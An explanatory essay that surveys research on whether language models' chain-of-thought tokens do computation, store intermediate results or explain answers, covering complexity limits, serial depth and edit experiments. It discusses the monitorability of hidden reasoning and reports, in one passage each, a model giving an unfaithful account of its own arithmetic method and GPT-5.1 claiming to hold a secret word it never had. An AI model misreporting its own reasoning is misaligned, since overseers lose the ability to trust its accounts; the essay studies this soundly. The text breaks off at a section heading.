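# Chain-of-thought tokens in language models: computation or explanation?

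## What reasoning tokens are, and two ways of reading them

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It may be a line or two of working for a school arithmetic problem, and it can run to thousands of words for a competition problem. Models answer many kinds of questions better when they write a CoT first, especially in mathematics and programming. Since 2024, the leading AI companies have trained their models to write one without being asked.

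Chain-of-thought text looks like an account of how the model got its answer, but researchers still disagree about whether it is one. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) use "reasoning tokens" for the symbols in their role in the model's computation, and "reasoning text" for what an English reader takes those same symbols to mean. The distinction is hard to keep in mind because both terms refer to the same string of characters.

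A plain sum is enough to keep the two apart:

4821 + 1377 + 9052 + 2618 + 3340

A model that adds from left to right might write the partial sums 6198, 15250 and 17868 before giving the answer, 21208.

### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A figure such as 15250 may be one token or several, depending on the tokeniser.

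The network then runs once over all the tokens so far, in what is called a forward pass. Each token position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token there. The vector passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a partial result from an early layer can remain in the stream until a later layer uses it. A researcher with access to the network can look for that result in the stream. The researcher can also use activation patching, which means copying values from one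 run into another to see whether the output changes.

Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get a set of weights, then brings the weighted sum of the values to the current position. This is how the position just before the answer could receive both 17868 and 3340. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones.

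At the top of the stack the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A selection rule picks one token, either the highest-scoring or a random draw weighted by the scores, and the software appends it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text. Levy and colleagues write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is one forward pass together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means joining the new token on at the end. Every pass has the same number of layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a written token.

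In practice, the software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value (KV) cache, so at each step it computes only the new position. The network could recompute everything in the cache exactly from the tokens, so the cache is not a private memory separate from the text.

It still matters for experiments. If a researcher alters a token halfway through a chain, the software must rebuild the cache from that point on, or the model will go on working partly from the old text. A researcher can also leave the text alone and alter the stored vectors. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) treats the token history and this internal work state as separate places to intervene, and distinguishes both from the characters on the screen. Later passes read the token history, not those characters, which are only a rendering of it.

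### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Models were originally made to write out intermediate steps because a forward pass has a fixed depth. GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed such failures at least partly to models having to do the whole task in one forward pass, where they can't use more computation on a harder problem. So they trained models to write the intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the training text recorded that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and then the answer, 86.

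The training sums had up to eight digits. Above a certain model size, the scratchpad models solved sums of that length, while models without a scratchpad failed even at the largest size tested. On nine- and ten-digit sums, which neither group had seen, the scratchpad models improved steadily with size and the others failed completely. Nye and colleagues suggested that the scratchpad could both help the model compute, by giving it extra computing time and a place to store intermediate state, and help explain its work, by letting people read it and find errors.

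Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without further training. They put eight example problems into the prompt with the reasoning written out, and the model followed the pattern. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters gained nothing and tended to produce fluent but illogical chains of reasoning.

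Wei and colleagues called the chain an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but acknowledged in the same sentence that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer. Much later work treated the chain as interpretable without repeating this caveat. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 21.7% of them base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain accurately describes the model's computation. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

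The next step was reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with the time it spent on a problem. OpenAI hid the raw chains from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. The company hoped to monitor the hidden chains for signs of manipulation, assuming they were "faithful and legible".

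*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training recipe of this kind in detail. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, some of them mixing English and Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. This improved readability but slightly reduced performance, which suggests that the tokens most useful to the model need not be the ones a person would find easiest to read.

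According to Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Outside researchers who want to edit a chain or look inside the network therefore work mostly with open models, often small ones. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings from these models may not apply to the strongest systems.

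### Four claims about the same text

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, summed up the state of knowledge for Quanta Magazine in a few words: written reasoning improves results, the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and a lot of it can come out without harm. Those remarks fit together only if one keeps apart several things people may mean when they say that a model "reasons in its chain of thought":

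1. The tokens raise accuracy.
2. The answer depends on the tokens.
3. The tokens mean to the model what they mean to a reader.
4. The tokens faithfully explain how the model reached its answer.

That the tokens raise accuracy is hardly in dispute, and sums of five numbers show it cleanly. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, who model reasoning tokens as actions that change only the agent's own thought state, put 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers to eleven open models. In the no-CoT condition the prompt stopped at the equals sign and the model had to answer at once. In the other condition the prompt continued with the partial sums, so that the example above would read:

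4821 + 1377 + 9052 + 2618 + 3340 = 6198 + 9052 + 2618 + 3340 = 15250 + 2618 + 3340 = 17868 + 3340 =

Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, went from 5% correct to 96%. Meta's Llama-2-7B went from zero to 49%, and all the other models improved too. But the researchers had supplied the correct partial sums, which left the model only one addition to do. The experiment measures how much the right tokens help once they are present. It doesn't show whether a model would have produced them, or which of them helped. A model could add 3340 to 17868 without using 6198 or 15250.

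To learn whether the answer depends on a particular step, a researcher has to change that step. Suppose a model has written 6198 and then 15250. The researcher replaces 15250 with 15350, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model now writes 17968 and then 21308, the answer is too high by exactly 100, as expected if it added the remaining numbers to the altered figure. The step is then load-bearing, meaning that later computation uses its content and changing it changes the answer in the predicted way. If the model still writes 21208, it reached the answer by another route, perhaps by going back to the five numbers in the question. The researcher deletes the later text because the model could otherwise continue the addition from the old 17868. An answer of 21208 would then show very little.

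Reading the chain is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish a problem many times from just before a given step and many times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. That sentence did not change how often it reached its original answer. Later it wrote, in similar words, that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its original answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

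Knowing that the answer depends on a step doesn't tell us what the step means either. A model could write every partial sum ten too high and subtract the ten whenever it reads one. For the example, it would write 6208, 15260 and 17878, and then the correct answer, 21208. Raising 15260 by 100 would raise the answer by 100, as before, so the answer depends on that step even though every partial sum is wrong as a reader would understand it. Levy and colleagues use a similar code, on a different number sequence, to argue that tokens can work as stored state without meaning what a reader takes them to mean.

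The worry is rather remote for ordinary sums. If the written figures are consistently the correct partial sums, and the model continues from an edited figure as it would from that number, the simplest explanation is that the model uses the figures with their ordinary meaning. This is harder to establish for a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach", because there is no correct value to check it against.

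Reasoning tokens can also be read as an explanation of the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They worried, for example, about a judge reading a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also insisted that tests of faithfulness exclude human judgement, because a person's approval of an explanation measures its plausibility.

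Some of the early evidence on chain of thought came from reading the chains. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains from one model that ended in correct answers, and found the logic and mathematics sound in all but two. The chains usually described a valid way to reach the answer, but reading them could not establish whether the model had reached it that way.

The first three claims about the five-number sum can all be true while the fourth is false. The partial sums could raise accuracy, the edit to 15350 could move the answer to 21308, and "15250" could stand for the number 15250, even if the model had copied that figure from a line reading "6198 + 9052 = 15250" earlier in the prompt. The chain would look the same and pass every test so far, but it would be false as an explanation, because a reader would think the model had added two numbers that it never added. Barez and colleagues describe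 a similar case, in which a model copies a planted, wrong total for the sides of a triangle into its working without mentioning where it came from. According to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), tests that alter or cut short a chain can likewise detect that a model relies on its chain, but not that it relies on nothing else, or that the chain reports all the relevant computation.

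Even without a planted line, the chain doesn't show how the model added 6198 and 9052. The model may have worked in columns from the right, or it may have used a method unlike any taught in school. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a sort of lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when asked about its method, it output a description of carrying digits. A scratchpad in the style of Nye and colleagues would show the carries, but not how the network got from 9 + 7 to a 6 and a carried 1, because the smallest written steps are still computed inside a forward pass.

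How much this omission counts against the chain depends on what one expects of an explanation. Levy and colleagues take it as a reason to stop treating the tokens as an explanation, since a list of intermediate results leaves out the procedure that produced them. Barez and colleagues are also sceptical, but they do not require the chain to report every internal computation. Their definition of faithfulness requires that the steps be causally relevant, so that altering them makes a difference, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning and not on some hidden motive, and that the chain include every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they waver on whether faithfulness strictly requires it, since a model can itself reason badly. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue against the sceptics that an omission alone does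 not make a chain unfaithful, because prose has to compress computation that is spread across the network.

The looser standard seems to fit the sum better. If the model did add from left to right, the partial sums correctly explain how it got from five numbers to one, but not how it did each addition. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring faithfulness by degrees, which would let such an explanation count as partly faithful. A copied 15250 is worse than an omission because it gives the reader a false belief about what the model did, and the reader couldn't detect the error from the text alone.

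## Reasoning tokens as extra serial computation

Reasoning tokens may raise accuracy because they let the model take more steps in a row. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Extra processors therefore don't reduce it.

Many researchers go further and argue that for some problems a model has no choice but to write. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

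1. A single forward pass has a fixed serial depth.
2. Some problems need more serial depth the longer the input gets.
3. Feeding written tokens back into the network adds serial depth.
4. So a model can solve such problems at every length only if it writes tokens on the way.

The two premises about the network follow from its design. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, and a written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A longer prompt gives the layers more to process in parallel but doesn't add any layers. The premise about problems comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, and doesn't depend on anything about language models.

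### Circuits, and a shuffle of five objects

Complexity theorists measure serial depth with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor per gate, the depth is also the running time. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

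A few classes of problems matter here. In the circuit classes, the size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC0: the depth stays constant however long the input is. AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
- NC1: each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of n.
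- L: an ordinary computer can solve the problem with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of n.
- P: an ordinary computer can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Each class contains the ones above it. Transformers, the networks described so far, fall within TC0 when they must answer in one pass, at least in theorists' formal models.

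Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use the composition of permutations as an example of a problem that seems to need more. Put five objects in a row, A B C D E, and follow a list of instructions:

- Swap the first two: B A C D E
- Move the first to the end: A C D E B
- Swap the first and the third: D C A E B
- Reverse the last three: D C B E A

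The task is to find the arrangement of five objects after a list of n instructions. This is easy for a model that writes down the arrangement after every instruction, because there are only 120 possible arrangements and each new one depends only on the previous arrangement and the current instruction.

Without writing, the model can't go down the list one instruction at a time, because a long enough list has more instructions than the network has layers. A shortcut is to combine instructions before applying them. The first two together amount to "move the second object to the end", which can be worked out without knowing where any object is. One helper could merge the first two instructions while another merged the third and fourth, and then a single step would combine the results. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm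 of the length of the list, which is why the problem belongs to NC1.

Constant-depth circuits in the class TC0 can track the order of four or fewer objects through a sequence of permutations, but nobody knows a constant-depth method for five. The five-object problem is as hard as any in NC1, so a TC0 method for it would yield one for every problem in NC1. Most theorists think no such method exists.

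### How power grows with the length of the chain

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing a given number of tokens. They write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on an input of length n, and prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

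TIME(t(n)) stands for what a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE is the same for cells of memory. So t tokens are enough to reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, and whatever a transformer does with t tokens, a machine could do with about that many cells of memory. They also prove an upper limit on time: the machine would need at most about t(n)² + n² steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. Different chain lengths then give quite different powers:

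| Tokens written on an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the shuffle |
| About n² | Also whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

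Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of reasoning tokens would help. To get a clear gain, the number of tokens has to grow about as fast as the length of the question.

The proof has the transformer write one token per machine step, recording what the machine did. To take the next step, the transformer needs the contents of the tape cell the machine has reached, so it has to find the last token that changed that cell. Attention can combine the machine's past moves to track its position on the tape, but it averages them instead of adding them, so the same position q comes out as q/i at the i-th token and q/j at the j-th. To make these match, the proof forms the vector (q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i) and scales it to length one, which removes i. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 only if they stand for the same cell, so attention can use them to look the cell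 up.

The tokens in this construction record a machine's moves. They can use any code that the model's weights can decode, so they don't need to look like English.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. With T written tokens, a transformer of constant depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, roughly by working out the gates one at a time. They also found that a logarithmic number of tokens adds little. Their transformers store every number with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow slowly with the length of the text, and this difference affects how much of the argument is proved.

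### Proved limits and trained models

The argument depends on TC0 being smaller than the classes above it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still describes L and P as "believed to be" more powerful than TC0. Both contain NC1, so a proof that NC1 is larger than TC0 would have shown that L and P are larger too. If all these classes were equal, a fixed number of layers could in principle handle the shuffle at any length.

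With fixed-precision numbers, no such assumption is necessary. Li and colleagues proved that these transformers stay within AC0 when they answer in one pass, and AC0 circuits provably can't do the shuffle. AC0 circuits also can't determine whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s, yet a single-layer transformer could do that task in Li and colleagues' experiments. These results don't conflict, because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and the experiment used short ones. We can therefore learn little from such a theorem about inputs of ordinary size.

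The shuffle example has the same weakness. Merging instructions in pairs takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions and twenty for a million. If a round takes a few layers, a network the size of GPT-3 has enough depth for any list that would fit in its prompt. Transformers do sometimes learn shallow shortcuts of this kind, as Boman points out. The depth limit should matter sooner for problems whose best known methods need far more serial steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Under widely held conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can do this planning.

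The argument is harder to apply to sums. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, however long the list, so the theorems don't imply that a model needs to write partial sums. Yet Qwen2.5-7B got hardly any of the five-number sums right until the partial sums were in its context. Weights that do the sum in one pass may well exist, but training didn't find them. The written tokens made up for something the model had not learned, rather than overcoming a mathematical limit on what it could compute.

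Boman points out that a theorem about capacity doesn't establish what a trained model has learned, and that a model can fail at a task its architecture could perform. Only experiments can connect theoretical capacity to what models learn, and the most direct ones are by Li and colleagues, who trained transformers of various depths on large amounts of synthetic data. One task was modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), which is in TC0. The other three were tasks that theorists think are inherently serial: composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On these three, transformers without a chain of thought either needed many layers or failed altogether, while transformers with one needed only a few layers, as one would expect if the chain makes up for missing depth.

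The evidence from large models is older and less direct. Merrill and Sabharwal cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 did worse on problems that required more successive steps. Either a lack of depth or a small chance of error at each step would produce that result.

### Width is not depth

A chain of thought also adds parallel width, meaning that the network has more positions at which to compute, even if no step depends on an earlier one. If someone adds a row of dots to the question, for example, the network can compute something at each dot that later positions can use. But filler tokens like these add no serial depth, because they are known in advance and so carry no information from the top layer back to the bottom.

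Replacing depth with width takes a great deal of width. A circuit could avoid successive steps by storing the right output for every possible input in a table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the input. For ten instructions in the shuffle, each of which can be any of the 120 rearrangements, it would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. Complexity theorists think that, for problems in general, a modest amount of extra width doesn't replace much depth.

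A gain from longer text is therefore not by itself evidence for the serial account. That account needs evidence that the later tokens depend on the earlier ones, or that the gain appears on serial tasks and not on parallel ones. The comparison by Li and colleagues comes close to this, since a single layer could handle the odd-or-even task without a chain of thought.

### How deep a forward pass is

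The theorems treat depth as a constant, so they are little help in working out how much a particular model can compute between one token and the next. Counting layers gives a rough measure, but architectures differ in how much computation each layer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count the steps of a circuit. They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most some power of the number of parameters. Without the size limit, an enormous lookup table would count as a shallow circuit. Opaque serial depth is the longest run of such steps between two points that people can read, such as one written token and the next.

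The paper illustrates how to count depth with a toy network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two steps: it multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps, because it multiplies four values by weights, adds them in two rounds of pairs, and applies the function. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add, which brings the network's depth to nine.

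Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is practically impossible, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models they run from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each can take. The formula for the largest is

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Going from a single token to 131,072 raises the bound by 340 steps, or 3%. That is how little serial depth the model gains from having more to read. If it writes a thousand tokens, by contrast, it can string together a thousand passes and more than 11 million steps.

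Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their counts are not quite on the same scale as those for Gemma. For a standard transformer, they get approximately

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vector at each position, S the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For GPT-3, with vectors of 12,288 numbers and room for 2,048 tokens, this gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Doubling the length of the text would add one step per layer and doubling the width would add four, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

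By this count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more.

A chain can have a low figure and still be hard to follow, because the measure counts a token as readable if the model originally learned it from human-made text or similar material, even if later training turns the chain into gibberish. The measure bounds how much serial work can happen between tokens, but it gives no information about what the tokens mean.

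### Serial depth without written tokens

A model can also gain serial depth without writing more tokens. A looped transformer runs the text through the same stack of layers several times before it outputs a token. In continuous latent reasoning, the network feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Either way, the number of serial steps grows with the number of repetitions. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

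So the conclusion that a model must write out intermediate steps holds only for networks without such loops, which may not include all of today's strongest models. According to press reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has said that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think its computation could still be two or three times as deep as that of the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Even a doubling would equal years of growth at the earlier pace, though it would still be tiny compared with the serial computation that a long written chain provides.

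### How much models do without writing

Depth limits what a model can do in one pass. Researchers measure how much it actually does by testing it without written reasoning, in the no-CoT condition. One measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people take to do the longest tasks the model can manage in this condition. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates these horizons for frontier models.

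Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has a lower perplexity. The base model is the network after it has learned to predict text and before any further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 10 means they are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain.

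These results suggest that most models leave much of their depth unused, and that better training lets them fit more of the work into the same number of layers. If models wrote out their reasoning only because they had run out of layers, a network that was better at predicting text but no deeper would gain nothing in the no-CoT condition. Some of the improvement may still come from added depth, because models with lower perplexity tend to be larger, and larger models usually have more layers. But depth has grown slowly, at least in open models, so it probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

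Some researchers have tried to train a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this training doesn't change the network's depth. So one model may be able to skip a step that another model of the same depth has to write down.

### Matching the chain to the problem

If tokens help by supplying serial steps, accuracy should depend on whether the chain is long enough for the problem. *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth. Logical depth measures how much work it takes to get from a description of something to the thing itself, which is separate from how long the description is. For example, the answer to a sum may be a single short number but still take many steps to work out.

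The researchers used prefix sums, the running totals of a list, because they could control how many steps each problem called for. They then varied how many steps the model had available. Accuracy stayed flat when the model had too few steps and rose as the number available approached the number called for. If extra length alone helped, accuracy would more likely have improved steadily. The result suggests that the models were adding step by step and had no shortcut. It doesn't show that the problems needed that many steps, since running totals can also be computed quickly in parallel.

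Wang and colleagues also deleted steps to see which ones mattered. Only a few did, and in the deeper problems these were mostly near the beginning. With GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they cut the opening steps from human-written solutions. The model was almost always right when it only had to read the answer off the remaining text, but it did much worse when it had to solve the problem again from what was left.

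The gap between the two jobs is a reason to be careful when interpreting any deletion test. A model may still answer correctly without a step because the step didn't contribute to the answer, or because a later line already contains its result. The worked solution of a word problem usually ends with the answer or something close to it, so the model could hardly fail the reading job. The solving job is more informative, but deleting a line there both forces the model to do that step itself and removes a number it could have looked up.

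## Reasoning tokens as stored intermediate results

Written tokens can also serve as memory. When a model adds 3340 to 17868, the sum of the first four numbers, it doesn't have to add those four again because 17868 is already in the text. On this account, the useful part of a chain is the results it keeps for later steps. Storage and serial depth usually go together, because a later step can start from a stored result, but the storage account makes separate predictions: words that hold no result should be unnecessary, a result should work as well in another notation as in digits, and changing a stored result should change whatever the model computes from it.

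### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues give the most general version of this account and call it State over Tokens. In computing, a state is the information a process needs in order to continue. Under their update rule, Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), the state is the whole text so far. A state doesn't have to record how the process reached it, and different computations can lead to the same one.

A thought experiment introduces the idea. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word, until you have written the solution. You would probably write down intermediate results, since nothing else survives the reset. But you might do several calculations in your head and write only the outcome, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Someone reading the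 board could then misunderstand what you did.

The whiteboard relies on our sense of what a person would do. Levy and colleagues make the same points more exactly with a short program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program multiplies the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, and adds up the products:

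1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42

Each call to the program computes one number and adds it to the list, much as each forward pass adds a token. The sixth call uses all five earlier numbers, but the list doesn't show the multiplication and addition involved. A reader couldn't work out the method from the list, because a different program could produce the same list by multiplying only the latest number by (4n + 2)/(n + 2), with n = 4 for the step from 14 to 42. Someone would have to edit the list to tell the programs apart. If the 2 were changed to a 3 and the other numbers stayed the same, the first program would give 47 and the second would still give 42.

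The list may also leave out results. A program that computed two numbers per call and wrote down only the second would produce 1, 5, 42. The list may also be written in a code, like the one that made every partial sum ten too high. With 10 added to each number, the list reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program works just as well if it subtracts the 10 before each calculation.

These examples show only that a state can be necessary to a computation without recording how it was done, and that the state can be written in a code that differs from the ordinary meaning a reader would assume. Levy and colleagues mention a reason to doubt that language models actually use such private codes. Models learn from a vast amount of human text, in which what follows a word usually fits its ordinary meaning. A private code would go against that training and take extra work to encode and decode.

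### Results that never appear in the text

If the text is the whole state, a model can't carry a secret from one pass to the next unless it can reconstruct the secret from the text. The 2026 paper *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* gives an example.

 

In a word-guessing game, GPT-5.1 wrote that it was thinking of a five-letter word and began taking guesses. When the user asked it to be honest, it replied that it had no word, because it had not written one into the conversation and had no hidden place to store one.

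That reply is slightly too strong as a description of transformers. A transformer can store a result in the vectors at earlier token positions and access it from later positions through attention, even if the result does not appear in the text. The update rule still holds because the network can recompute those vectors from the text, but a person reading the text would not find the result.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found results stored this way. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100% accuracy. A network of the same design trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and so did a network with 12 layers.

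Inside the successful network, each attention head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits and stored their product in the vector at the current position. The second layer then collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The hundreds digit of 3773 × 6821, for example, depends on 7 × 1, 7 × 2 and 3 × 8, plus anything carried over. Bai and colleagues also trained a network to multiply perfectly without written steps, by adding a training signal that pushed it to represent the running sum internally. So the network already had the capacity to store the intermediate results, but ordinary training had failed to make it do so.

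### Written values as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested the storage account's predictions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, with about 90,000 training problems for most problem sizes. One task was long multiplication, where the chain works digit by digit, with lines such as "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1", then gives each partial product and adds them up.

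The other task was to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total, starting at the top left and moving only right or down. The usual method finds the best total for each square in turn, by taking the larger of the totals above and to the left and adding the square's own number. One grid begins

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 59 |
| 41 | 61 | 7 |

and the chain for that corner reads

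| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 79 |
| 56 | 117 | 124 |

The 117 is 56 + 61, because the 56 to its left is larger than the 20 above it.

The model was almost always right with a chain, but without one it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger numbers. The same happened as the grids grew. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the chain is essential for these problems, but the two-layer network that multiplied four-digit numbers without one suggests that whether a chain is needed depends on the training.

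The researchers then removed the words from the multiplication chains, so that "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7*2 4 1". (The grid chains had no words to remove.) Accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes rose, as the storage account predicts. But they trained a separate model on the shortened chains, so the result shows only that a model can learn to do without the words. A model that already writes them might still use them.

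To test whether the notation matters, the researchers replaced written numbers with single vectors. Each digit got ten slots, with a 1 in the slot for its value and 0 in the others, so the vector for 117 has three 1s among its first thirty entries. They added one layer to the model to read these vectors and another to predict them. In multiplication, each vector held the digit and carry from one small step, while the partial products stayed in ordinary digits. Accuracy was almost identical to that of the full chain. In the grid problems, each vector held a whole total, and accuracy fell, with a 9% drop on four-by-five grids.

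The notation therefore seems to matter little, at least for small values. But Zhu and colleagues designed the code themselves and trained the model to produce the correct vectors. This was more like teaching the model new numerals than letting it store results in its own way.

The most direct test was to change a stored value. On four-by-four problems of both kinds, they replaced one number in the model's chain with a random one of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. An edit counted as successful if the output matched what the procedure would give with the altered number. In 8493 × 7, for example, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the product from 59451 to 59471, exactly as it should. Edits to the grids succeeded more often than edits to the multiplications, which came out as follows:

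| Outcome of the edit in multiplication | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output changed as expected | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Model took a shortcut around the edited value | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Model added the partial products wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
| Partial product did not match its digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Other errors | 62 | 0.6% |

The shortcuts usually occurred when the model multiplied by 0 or 1. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed accordingly, but the product did not. The model had apparently copied 7967 from the question instead of assembling the product from the digits it had written.

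The 73.8% figure may also slightly overstate the evidence that reasoning tokens store intermediate results, because some of the edits changed the final product on the last line of the chain, where the model only had to copy the altered number into its answer.

### Where the comparison with variables breaks down

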